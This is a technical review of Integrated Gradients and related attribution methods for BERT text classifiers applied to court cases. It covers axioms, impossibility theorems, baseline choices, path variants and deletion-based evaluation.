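The proof of completeness works for any smooth curve, but different curves divide the total differently. For F = x₁ × x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), Lerma and Lucas show that x₁'s score is the area under the curve in the unit square and x₂'s score is the area above it. The straight line gives each input a score of 1/2, while a path that raises x₁ fully before x₂ gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1.

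To justify the straight line, Sundararajan and colleagues first used Eric Friedman's 2004 result that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance. They then argued that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Friedman's result comes from work on cost sharing, the problem of dividing a joint bill among people with different demands. In cost sharing, IG corresponds to a rule that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974.

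"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" acknowledges that an average over several paths can satisfy the same axioms as Integrated Gradients, so the axioms alone do not single out Integrated Gradients. One such method, Shapley-Shubik, switches the inputs one at a time from their baseline values to their real ones, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages these changes over every possible order.

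Sundararajan and colleagues give the example F = min(x₁, x₂), with the baseline at (0, 0) and the input at (1, 3). Along the straight line between them, x₁ is the smaller input, so only x₁ has a nonzero gradient and IG gives scores of 1 and 0. Shapley-Shubik switches the inputs from their baseline values one at a time and averages over both orders. The first switch leaves F at 0 and the second raises it to 1, so each input scores 1/2. Suppose that x₁ measures how clearly a text describes an injury, x₂ measures how clearly it blames the police, and the logit follows the weaker of the two. IG gives all the credit to the injury because it limits the output all along the line, while Shapley-Shubik splits the credit because the output needs both. Both methods satisfy all six axioms, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

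The table shows the results of both methods and occlusion on some small functions, always with a baseline of (0, 0). Each cell gives the scores for x₁ and x₂.

| Function and input | IG | Shapley-Shubik | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1) | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 |
| x₁² × x₂ at (1, 1) | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 |
| min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 |
| min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 0.99) | 0, 0.99 | 0.495, 0.495 | 0.99, 0.99 |
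| min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at (1, 3) | 1/4, 3/4 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 |

IG scores can also change abruptly when the model's output barely changes. If x₂ falls from 1.01 to 0.99 while x₁ stays at 1, min(x₁, x₂) changes by only 0.01, but all the credit moves from x₁ to x₂. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves that IG scores can jump like this in networks with ReLU or maximum functions. If a network's gradients change gradually, its IG scores can change only so fast. BERT is smooth, but this limit can still be high if its gradients change quickly.

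We can compare IG and Shapley values on a text by giving each token a dial that moves its embedding from the baseline, at 0, to its real value, at 1. The sum of a token's 768 IG scores equals the IG score of its dial. IG uses only points where all the dials have the same setting. As *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) explains, Shapley values use only points where every dial is at 0 or 1. The two methods agree for some functions, including sums of products in which no dial appears twice in the same product.

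If the baseline consists of mask tokens, every corner is a sequence that BERT can receive, whereas a half-scaled embedding corresponds to no word. Sundararajan and colleagues object that mixtures of input and baseline may be unlike anything the model saw in training, but the same objection applies to IG's intermediate points. They also object to the amount of computation. A 20-token text has 2²⁰ corners, so exact Shapley values need over a million runs of the model, compared with at most a few hundred for IG. In practice, analysts estimate the values from a sample of the orders.

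### Corrections to the uniqueness claims

Lundstrom and colleagues found that Friedman's theorem does not carry over to neural networks. In cost sharing, higher demand never lowers the total cost, and nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as an input rises, and its attributions can be negative. This allows methods that Friedman's setting excludes.

Their counterexample uses F = x₁ × x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). The path goes up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0). F does not change on the first segment, the second gives x₁ a score of 1, and the third gives x₂ a score of −1. This method satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance. But x₂ gets −1 even though its value is the same in the input and the baseline. A monotone path, on which no input reverses direction, could not produce a negative score for this function.

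To exclude such methods, Lundstrom and colleagues added an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if moving any input from its baseline value towards its real value never lowers F. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom are exactly the monotone path methods and averages of them. No one has shown whether methods that don't use paths at all could satisfy the original axioms alone.

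The symmetry step also fails as Sundararajan and colleagues stated it. Lerma and Lucas point out that symmetry restricts the path only when two inputs share both their real and their baseline values, so a method can follow a straight line in those cases and a curve in all others. They consider this counterexample artificial and see no reason to abandon the straight line because of it. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) offers a more practical counterexample, a path that adapts to the model's gradients and still preserves symmetry. But the path differs from model to model, so the method can violate linearity, which requires its scores for two models to add up to its scores for their sum.

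Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, proved new uniqueness results:

- Among methods that use a single monotone path, only IG satisfies both symmetry preservation and affine scale invariance. The latter means that scores do not change when an input's units do, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit.
- Only IG satisfies linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality. Proportionality applies when F depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, and it requires each score to be proportional to the input's value.
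- For smooth functions, only IG satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and symmetric monotonicity. Symmetric monotonicity compares rates: if F never rises faster with x_i than G does with x_j, then x_i's score in F per unit of movement may not exceed x_j's score in G.
- For smooth functions, only IG divides every product of powers in proportion to the exponents and gives scores for polynomial approximations of F that approach its scores for F.

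The proportionality result repairs an earlier claim in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019), which had tried to derive IG from a similar list of axioms without non-decreasing positivity. Proportionality also separates IG from Shapley-Shubik. In the last row of the table, where the inputs are 1 and 3, only the IG scores are in the ratio 1 to 3. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that the axiom seems more natural for investors sharing a return than for a model's inputs. The numbers in a word embedding are not amounts of anything, so it's hard to see why credit should be proportional to them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think there is probably no single best method, and recommend IG where its distinctive axioms suit the problem.

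Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue instead that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They show that if a method satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom, its scores equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method also responds smoothly to changes in the model, the remainder is at most L × d × M/2 in size, where d is the number of inputs, M is the model's greatest curvature and L is a constant for the method. All these methods therefore give nearly the same scores for a nearly linear model. The bound is of little use for BERT, because d is in the thousands even for a short sentence.

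They propose to keep only linearity and build scores from simple yes-or-no functions. In the version they work out for two inputs between 0 and 1, a feature's score is the output averaged over all values of the other feature. Without the dummy axiom, a feature that the function does not use can get a nonzero score. For f(x, y) = x(1 − x) at x = 1, this version gives 1/6 to y, even though the function does not depend on it, and 0 to x.

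### A score of zero does not show that the model ignores a word

Integrated Gradients (IG) can give a score of 0 to the only feature a function depends on. Let f(x) = x(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The output rises from 0 to 0.25 at the halfway point and falls back to 0. The gradient, 1 − 2x, is positive in the first half and negative in the second, and averages zero, so IG gives x a score of 0. Every complete method must do the same, because its scores must add up to the total change in output, which is zero, and x is the only feature.

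A word in a court case can score zero for several reasons:

- Its effect can cancel along the line, as in x(1 − x).
- Its 768 scores can cancel when the analyst adds them up.
- Its embedding can equal the baseline, which makes every distance zero.
- Another word can be the limiting factor. In min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), x₂ gets zero from IG, but setting x₂ to its baseline value would remove the entire output.

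The last case matters most for an audit. Suppose the applicant's nationality scores zero in every legal case. A classifier that ignores nationality would produce this result, but so could one that uses it in any of these ways. The analyst needs a counterfactual swap to find out whether changing the nationality changes the prediction.

Non-zero scores are better evidence than zero scores. By the dummy axiom, an input that F does not use always scores zero, so a non-zero score proves that F depends on that input somewhere. For IG, F may depend on it only at points between the baseline and the text that correspond to no actual words.

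*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) proposes an axiom against cancellation, under which the absolute values of the scores must add up to the size of the change in output. This does not help with x(1 − x), because the output does not change and the score must still be zero. The axiom also conflicts with cases where inputs push the output in opposite directions. If F = x₁ − x₂ and both inputs go from 0 to 1, every path gives them scores of 1 and −1, whose absolute values add up to 2 even though F does not change. Court cases usually contain facts on both sides, so a method for them has to allow scores that offset each other.

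### The impossibility theorems

Analysts often want to know how the output would respond if one input changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that for a wide class of models, complete and linear methods cannot guarantee a better answer than guessing. These methods include IG and SHAP, a popular family based on Shapley values. The paper's version of linearity is weaker than the axiom above. It requires only that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

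The theorem concerns a statistical test in which an analyst sees only the attributions and must decide between two descriptions of how the output varies when feature j moves by up to δ, for instance "it rises" and "it falls". Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct decision over all the models that fit the first description, and sensitivity is the same quantity for the second. The theorem states that specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and no rule based on these attributions can raise one above 0.5 without lowering the other below it.

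The theorem's first main assumption is that the baseline gives some weight to values outside the range the analyst is asking about, as a distant baseline does. The second is that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in either of the two ways inside the range and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

The proof relies on the gap between the baseline and the range of interest. Take one feature with a baseline of 0, an input of 1 and a range of interest from 0.9 to 1.1. Model A is F(x) = 2x. Model B climbs steadily from 0 to 2.2 at x = 0.9 and then falls with a slope of −2, so it also outputs 2 at x = 1. IG gives the feature a score of 2 in both models, but a small increase in the feature from x = 1 raises the output of A and lowers that of B. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any two local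 behaviours and any score. We therefore cannot infer from a positive score that more of a feature raises the output, or from a zero score that the output is insensitive to it.

Sarpong and Commey misstate the result when they summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. IG satisfies its axioms, but satisfying them is not enough to answer questions about local changes. For a small enough change, the plain gradient is enough, because it depends only on the model's behaviour at the input, while IG also depends on behaviour far from it.

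A worst-case theorem leaves open whether attributions work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the problem extends beyond contrived models. For the simple family F(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the sign of any complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope at x = 1 in 25 to 50 per cent of cases. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image, and tested whether attributions revealed which direction of change would raise the output and which features the output was sensitive to. IG and SHAP performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

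None of the datasets contained text, and the image tests concerned single pixels, which matter less than most words. The theorem assumes inputs that vary continuously, although Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof extends to discrete inputs with more than a few values. People analyzing text usually want to know what would happen if "handcuffed" were missing or replaced, and the min(x₁, x₂) example already shows that an IG score does not necessarily show this.

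#### Ways round the theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs. They prove that n random trials detect a feature that matters with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ, and never flag one that does not. Here ε is the smallest change in output that counts, δ is the range of the feature, and L is a limit on how fast the output can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five trials give a probability of at least 0.92. The number of trials needed rises steeply when several features may change together. For ten features, they estimate that a probability above 0.9 requires about 20,000 trials. Testing a few chosen words in a judgment therefore takes little compute, but testing all combinations of its words is not feasible.

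Knowing more about the model can also make an explanation more informative. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it leaves a less complex set of functions that the model might be computing than the prediction alone does. They measure complexity by how well the functions in the set can fit random labels. The gradient at one input is not informative if the analyst knows only that the model is differentiable, but it becomes informative if the developer can guarantee that the model's gradients and curvature are small, or that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input.

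Günther and colleagues analysed the plain gradient on tabular data. Their proof does not automatically cover IG, because IG also uses gradients from other points. But they doubt that current explanations of single predictions would be appropriate under Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. They think these explanations would need extra information about the model's simplicity or stability.

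*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) attributes the problem to scoring features one at a time. It proves that such scores can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that scores for groups can succeed. For x₁ × x₂, a group score assigns the whole output to the pair, while any division between the two features is partly a convention. The same is true of "never released", because neither word alone has the meaning of the phrase. Group scores avoid this division, but someone has to choose the groups, and a group's score does not show which of its words could be removed without changing the prediction.

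### Attribution as a causal question about the program

An analyst who removes a word from the input must also decide whether to change the words that usually accompany it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treat this as a causal question. They distinguish the real features of a person or case from the numbers that the analyst feeds into the program. The input numbers cause the output, whatever the causal relations among the real features. To measure the influence of these numbers, the analyst therefore sets some of them directly and leaves the others unaffected.

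The original theory of SHAP filled in missing features with values typical of cases that share the known ones. Janzing and colleagues show that this can give credit to a feature the model never uses. In their example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability and always match. At (1, 1), the output is 0.5 above average. Under the original theory, x₂ gets half of this, 0.25, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁. If the analyst draws missing features without regard to the known ones, x₂ correctly gets 0. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same fault in a linear model of diabetes progression, where all seven of the ten features that the model did not use received non-zero scores.

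In court cases, a state's name may often appear with a certain type of complaint. Even if a classifier uses only the words about the complaint, an attribution method based on typical cases could still give the state's name a nonzero score, suggesting a bias that the classifier doesn't have. IG with a fixed baseline avoids this error because it satisfies the dummy axiom. Scores based on typical cases may still be useful for measuring how closely the classifier's outputs are associated with the state's name in real cases.

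Even without this error, IG's score for a word can differ from the effect of removing that word alone, because IG changes all the words together. Sarpong and Commey therefore warn against reading attributions as causal effects.

A model can also predict better by using a feature that is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a count of violent words reflects both the severity of the ill-treatment and the length of the document, and length is unrelated to the court's finding. A model can estimate severity better by subtracting a multiple of the length from the count. Length is then a suppressor variable, one that helps a prediction only by cancelling noise in another feature. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, IG, SHAP and LIME all give such variables non-zero scores. The score for length would correctly show that the model uses it, but an analyst would be wrong to infer that longer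 cases tend to succeed or fail.

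## Choosing the baseline and the path

IG explains the difference between a model's output for a text and its output at the baseline, so changing the baseline changes what the scores describe. Suppose a linear model gives a weight of 2 to the share of paragraphs that describe violence, and that share is 0.3 in one case. With a baseline of zero, the feature scores 2 × (0.3 − 0) = +0.6, because it raises the logit relative to a case without violence. With a baseline at the feature's mean of 0.5, it scores 2 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.4, because it lowers the logit relative to an average case. Both scores are correct, but readers need to know the baseline to tell which comparison the colours show.

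Cui and Fan (2026) point out in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* that some methods have an unstated baseline. Gradient-times-input, for example, implicitly uses a baseline of zero. If an analyst applies it to vectors deep inside a network, the baseline is a set of zeros at that layer, and there may be no input that produces them. Cui and Fan instead choose a baseline input, run it through the lower layers, and use the resulting vectors as the baseline for the deeper layer. They worked with image models, but the same method would suit IG applied to the chunk vectors of a long court case.

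### Why text has no black image

For image classifiers, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image as the baseline, a valid input that people readily accept as a picture of nothing. But IG gives every black pixel in the real image a score of zero, because its value is the same in the baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, an article on image networks, connects the choice of baseline to what it means for a feature to be missing.

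An empty document is the nearest textual equivalent of a blank input, but IG needs a baseline with as many vectors as the input, so the analyst has to fill each position with something the network will process like any other token. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, warns that ambiguity over baselines may seriously damage the explanations' credibility. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) found that, on tabular data, the choice of baseline could dramatically affect attribution quality and that no baseline was best everywhere.

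### Zero vectors, padding and average embeddings

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the zero vector as the baseline for text, though they acknowledge that it matches no valid input. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a vector of length zero represents complete unimportance. This argument predates BERT, whose LayerNorm rescales each vector. It still partly holds if the analyst zeroes only the word vectors, because a short word vector contributes less when added to its position vector, but it is weak if the analyst zeroes the whole sum.

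Padding tokens fill up short texts so that a computer can process several texts together. A padding baseline uses these tokens to stand in for missing words and lets the model attend to them, although models are normally told to ignore padding. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that the padding embedding is untrained, so it could happen to lie close to a word with a specific meaning. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, object for nearly the opposite reason, suggesting that training may have altered the embedding. An analyst can settle the matter for a particular model by listing the words nearest to its padding vector.

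The average embedding avoids favouring any single word, but it depends on what the analyst averages over. An average over the vocabulary gives a rare word piece the same weight as "the", while common words dominate an average over the training texts. Either average probably doesn't match the embedding of any word.

Aghababaei and colleagues compared zero, padding, average and mask-token baselines on their RoBERTa model of agency, using two deletion tests that the next section examines. Comprehensiveness is the change in output when the analyst removes the highest-scoring words, and sufficiency is the change when the analyst keeps only those words. The mask baseline did worst on both, by a small but statistically significant margin, and the other three were about equal. The researchers chose the zero baseline because the model's output at that baseline and the integration error were both low.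 The mask baseline had the lowest integration error, so the baseline with the lowest error may not rank the words best.

Cui and Fan would judge attributions by their completeness error, which is the gap between the sum of the attributions and the difference in the model's output between the input and the baseline. This error measures how accurately IG was computed for a given baseline. It can't be used to choose between baselines, because with enough steps the attributions add up to the correct total for any of them.

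### The mask token

BERT learned partly by guessing words hidden behind a mask token. Enguehard argues that this token is a better baseline than padding because it replaces random words during training, which ideally leaves it as close to one word as to any other. He tested both baselines on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with three datasets of film reviews. IG did better with the mask token in all nine combinations of model and dataset, on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. For BERT on the SST2 dataset, comprehensiveness was 0.235 with padding and 0.345 with the mask token.

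This contradicts the result of Aghababaei and colleagues, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell why. One used sentiment classifiers with 50 steps, and the other used 300 steps with a model that scores agency. A deletion test also has to replace the removed words with something, and it may favour a baseline made of that same replacement. Neither result justifies assuming that a particular baseline token is best for a court classifier.

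Sinha Roy and Kundu support the mask token with a different measurement. They recorded the model's output for baselines of different lengths, on the principle that a good baseline should have an output near zero:

| Baseline | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Padding | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

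The model and the scale are unspecified. If the figures are differences between two logits, the padding baseline at 100 tokens corresponds to a probability of 0.75 for one class, and the mask baseline to 0.52. The mask token has little advantage at a length of one token, and the measurements stop far short of the 510 tokens of text in a full BERT chunk. An analyst working on court cases would need to repeat the measurements at that length.

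A model can give a low output for a row of masks without treating them as missing text. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that replacing a word with a mask is meaningful only if the model's training included such replacements. Otherwise the new output shows how the model extrapolates to an unfamiliar input, which they say is the case with zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks. They trained their own model, Steerling-8B, on texts with anywhere from none to all of the tokens masked, so it has a learned response to any proportion of missing words. They are defending their own model, but the requirement is reasonable for any model.

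BERT meets this condition only in part. In pretraining, it had to predict about 15 per cent of the tokens, most of which were masked. A judgment with one masked word therefore resembles its pretraining data, but a row of 510 masks does not. Fine-tuning BERT as a court classifier usually involves no masks. A developer could add them at that stage, but an auditor who did so would be examining a different classifier from the one in use. GPT-style models generally have no mask token, so Enguehard suggests padding for them, while Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest either padding or zero vectors.

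Madsen and colleagues use occlusion, replacing one token at a time and recording the change in the logit. Their requirement, if applied strictly, would count against IG with any of these baselines, because training on masked texts exposes a model only to whole words and whole masks. IG also uses mixtures of the two, for example a vector that is 40 per cent word and 60 per cent mask.

### Real texts as baselines

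An analyst can avoid artificial baselines by comparing the case with real ones. Expected Gradients, a variant of IG, does this by sampling n real inputs x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ⁿ⁾ and averaging the results:

EG_i(x) = (1/n) × Σ_{k=1…n} IG_i(x, x⁽ᵏ⁾)

The scores add up to the output for the case minus the average output for the sampled inputs, so they explain how the case differs from typical ones. If the analyst samples only complaints about ill-treatment, the total no longer includes the amount added to the output just because the case is about ill-treatment.

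Using sampled cases as baselines suits features with fixed meanings, such as age or income, better than it suits text. IG pairs tokens by position, so it interpolates between the 40th token of the sampled case and the 40th token of the case being explained, whatever the two words are. Suppose that "tortured" adds 2 to the logit wherever it appears and "applicant" adds nothing. If the case has "applicant" in position 40 and a sampled case has "tortured" there, "applicant" scores 0 − 2 = −2. If one sampled case in ten has "tortured" in that position and the rest have neutral words, the average score is −0.2. The score reflects a word that is missing from the case, but the highlighting would present "applicant" as evidence against a violation. The analyst must also pad or cut the sampled texts to the length of the case.

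Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Integrated Gradients for Feature Attribution*, object to giving every sampled baseline equal weight. They compute IG scores for each baseline and give more weight to those that require masking fewer top-scoring features to halve the model's output. With 5 to 10 baselines per image and six image networks, the area under the deletion curve was 24 to 35 per cent lower (better) than with Expected Gradients, and the attributions' overlap with object outlines was 10 to 17 per cent higher.

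The improvement in the deletion score is unsurprising, because Tran and colleagues chose the weights with a deletion test. The overlap figure is more independent, but it measures agreement with people's view of the picture. Their proof that weighting makes the scores more stable assumes that each weight is inversely proportional to the variance of that baseline's scores, and the deletion test does not ensure this. The weights also differ from input to input, which makes it harder to audit court predictions. Two cases with the same score for "handcuffed" would be compared with different mixtures of reference cases.

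The analyst can also write a baseline for the case at hand. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, call for medically meaningful baselines in medical applications. In law, this could be the same statement of facts with one circumstance changed, such as "escorted" in place of "handcuffed", and the tokens aligned. IG then assigns the whole change in the logit to that word, so its score equals the result of a counterfactual swap. If the analyst changes two circumstances, IG divides their joint effect between them. Unchanged words score zero, even if the model relies on them heavily, because their embeddings are the same in the input and the baseline.

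### Inputs with a neutral prediction

Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the model's output at the baseline is near zero. The scores then add up to roughly the output itself, so a reader can interpret them with little reference to the baseline. An analyst could also search for a baseline that meets this condition, for instance by adjusting its vectors until the logits for "violation" and "no violation" are equal.

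An input can produce a neutral output without being empty. A case with strong facts on both sides may have equal logits, and so may a text altered slightly to fool the model. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore also require that the baseline contain no signal. Otherwise, the scores would partly reflect the baseline's content. A search for equal logits can also end at many different baselines, which may give different attributions.

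Cui and Fan reject the output rule and argue that the analyst should choose the baseline based on the input and accept whatever output it produces. Their example is an object-detection network, which returns boxes and class scores even for a black image. No single input is likely to bring all of these to zero. A court classifier that predicts violations of several articles has the same problem, because an input that is neutral for Article 6 may produce a high score for a violation of Article 8.

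Equal logits may also be the wrong target for the baseline. If 80 per cent of the training cases are violations, a well-calibrated classifier with no information about a case should give "violation" a probability of 0.80, which puts its logit ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 above the logit for "no violation". Forcing the two logits to be equal would add this 1.39 to the total of the word scores, although it comes from the mix of cases in the training data. It is simpler to keep a baseline that makes sense as an input, report its output, and state that the scores explain the difference between that output and the output for the actual case.

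### Points between words

BERT represents each of its about 30,000 tokens as a point in a 768-dimensional space. A straight line from "police" to the mask embedding therefore passes through vectors that don't correspond to any word. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, argue that the gradients there may be unreliable because the model was not trained on such vectors. In their tests with BERT on SST2, the average distance from points on the path to the nearest word was 0.302 with IG and 0.173 with one version of their own method, Discretized IG.

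Discretized IG builds its path from points close to real word embeddings. It first searches the word's nearest neighbours for an anchor, another word that lies roughly in the direction of the baseline. If any number in the anchor's embedding falls outside the range between the word and the baseline, the method replaces it with the word's own value moved one step towards the baseline. Suppose the word is (1.0, 0.8), the baseline is (0, 0), the anchor is (0.7, 0.9) and there are 10 steps. The 0.7 stays because it is between 0 and 1.0, but the 0.9 is above 0.8, so it becomes 0.8 − 0.8/10 = 0.72. The next point on the path is therefore (0.7, 0.72), and the search continues from the anchor. One version picks the anchor that needs the smallest adjustment, and the other picks the anchor with the most numbers already in range.

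The adjustment keeps every number moving in one direction, but the points can be far apart, and then the scores do not add up to the change in output. Sinha Roy and Kundu measured median errors of 30 to 110 per cent for Discretized IG. Their own version, Uniform Discretized IG, marks evenly spaced points on the straight line and chooses a word near each one, which keeps the path close to the line. Its median errors were still 15 to 31 per cent, well above the 5 per cent limit that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. Inserting midpoints between successive points reduces the error, but the midpoints again do not correspond to words.

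Sanyal and Ren reported that Discretized IG did better than IG and three other gradient-based methods in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, using a padding baseline throughout. Enguehard repeated the comparison with both baseline tokens and added his own method, Sequential IG. The table gives comprehensiveness for BERT, where higher is better.

| Dataset and baseline | IG | Discretized IG | Sequential IG |
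|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, padding | 0.235 | 0.292 | 0.393 |
| SST2, mask | 0.345 | 0.287 | 0.392 |
| IMDB, padding | 0.117 | 0.192 | 0.352 |
| IMDB, mask | 0.302 | 0.207 | 0.364 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, padding | 0.201 | 0.267 | 0.360 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, mask | 0.307 | 0.293 | 0.390 |

Discretized IG beats IG when the baseline is padding but loses to it when the baseline is mask tokens. The same reversal occurs for RoBERTa and DistilBERT on all three datasets. Enguehard takes this as evidence against the idea that keeping the path close to real words matters much. At the least, the benefit of such a path depends on the baseline.

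The choice of baseline affects the evidence for Uniform Discretized IG, which uses the mask token as its baseline. Sinha Roy and Kundu report a comprehensiveness of 0.389 for DistilBERT on SST2, against 0.248 for IG. But their SST2 figures for IG are identical to those that Sanyal and Ren published for a padding baseline, so the comparison probably changes both the baseline and the path. Enguehard measured 0.445 for plain IG with a mask baseline on the same model and dataset. Enguehard's figures for plain IG are higher than Sinha Roy and Kundu's for Uniform Discretized IG in all six combinations of model and film-review dataset that the two papers share. The experiments were separate, so small differences mean little, but the results give no reason to credit the new path with the improvement. Uniform Discretized IG also takes about six times as long as IG with the same number of steps.

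### Moving one word at a time

Enguehard objects to the straight line for a different reason. IG moves every word towards the baseline at once, so the half-way text may have no clear meaning, or a different one from the original. Sequential IG moves one word at a time to the mask embedding while the others keep their real values. With masks as the baseline, it had higher comprehensiveness than IG in seven of his nine combinations.

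The scores have a simpler interpretation than the method suggests. Let x̄⁽ⁱ⁾ be the text with only word i masked. As Enguehard notes, completeness holds for each word separately:

Σ_j SIG_ij(x) = F(x) − F(x̄⁽ⁱ⁾)

The right-hand side is the occlusion score for that word. With exact integration, Sequential IG ranks words exactly as masking them one at a time would, because the final step only divides all the scores by the same number. The points between the word and the mask don't affect the word's total. This may explain why the method does well on tests that delete words. It also means the method shares occlusion's weakness with words that can stand in for each other, such as "beaten" and "tortured".

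This method also takes much more computation than masking. For a case of 4,300 tokens, 50 steps per token require 215,000 gradient evaluations, whereas masking each token once takes 4,301 ordinary runs, including one for the original text. Enguehard needed about five days to process 2,000 film reviews with BERT on one graphics processor. He found that 10 steps gave better results than IG with 250, as one would expect if the integral adds nothing to the word scores. Aghababaei and colleagues, using a zero baseline, found that the method improved on IG only in comprehensiveness and only for texts of up to about ten tokens, and that it took ten times as long to run.

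Sequential IG's scores also need not add up to the difference in the model's output between the text and a fully masked baseline. In one of Enguehard's tests, their sum was off by 4.82, compared with 0.30 for IG. An analyst who wants to know how the output changes without a particular word can use occlusion directly. IG remains useful for dividing one overall change among all the words, provided the comparison with the baseline is worth making.

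### Reporting how much the baseline matters

Zero vectors, padding and masks are all meant to represent a text with its words missing, so any difference between their scores measures how uncertain the explanation is. A sample of real cases represents other texts, with their words present, so its scores may legitimately differ. Averaging all four sets of scores would mix comparisons with a missing text and comparisons with real ones.

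Suppose a case has a logit lead of 2.4 for "violation", and the three missing-word baselines have leads of −0.6, 0.4 and 1.2. The totals to divide among the words are then 3.0, 2.0 and 1.2. "Handcuffed" scores 2.6, 1.7 and 1.0, which is 83 to 87 per cent of each total. "Applicant" scores 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1. The analyst can report that "handcuffed" received most of the credit under all three baselines, but should not report a direction for "applicant", because the sign of its score changes. Scaling each set of scores so that its highest value is 1 would hide the difference in totals.

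Across a test set, the analyst can report how often the top word changes with the baseline, how many of the top ten words remain, and how many words change sign. Averages alone could hide a group of cases, such as the longest ones, in which the highlighting depends almost entirely on the baseline. The analyst should also report the model's output at each baseline, which determines the sum of the attributions for a given text, and describe exactly how each baseline was built, including which vectors were replaced and whether the position vectors and the start and end markers stayed in place.

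It helps to choose the main baseline before looking at any highlighting. Otherwise an analyst who expects the model to rely on ill-treatment can try baselines until words about ill-treatment rank highest. If the analyst uses a deletion test to choose, they should run it on separate cases, because a baseline selected for its score on certain cases will score better on those than on new ones.

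## Testing attributions by deleting and keeping words

If an attribution correctly identifies the words that matter to a classifier, deleting those words should change the output, and keeping only those words should preserve it. Deletion tests score attributions on this basis. An analyst can run them on real court cases without knowing the correct attributions.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

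The usual definitions come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for rationales in seven language tasks. Let p(x) be the probability of the class the model predicts for the full text x, and let R be the rationale, for example the ten words with the highest IG scores. For a shortened text, p still refers to that same class, even if the model would now predict a different one.

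comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. Suppose a classifier gives "violation" a probability of 0.90 for a full case, 0.55 after the analyst deletes the rationale, and 0.80 for the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is the drop from deleting the rationale, 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35, and sufficiency is the drop from keeping only the rationale, 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10.

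Both measures use probabilities, which change little when the classifier is already confident, so they can make a good rationale look weak. If deleting the rationale cuts the logit lead for "violation" by 2, comprehensiveness is 0.38 when the lead was 2 but only 0.10 when it was 4. The logits are therefore worth reporting too.

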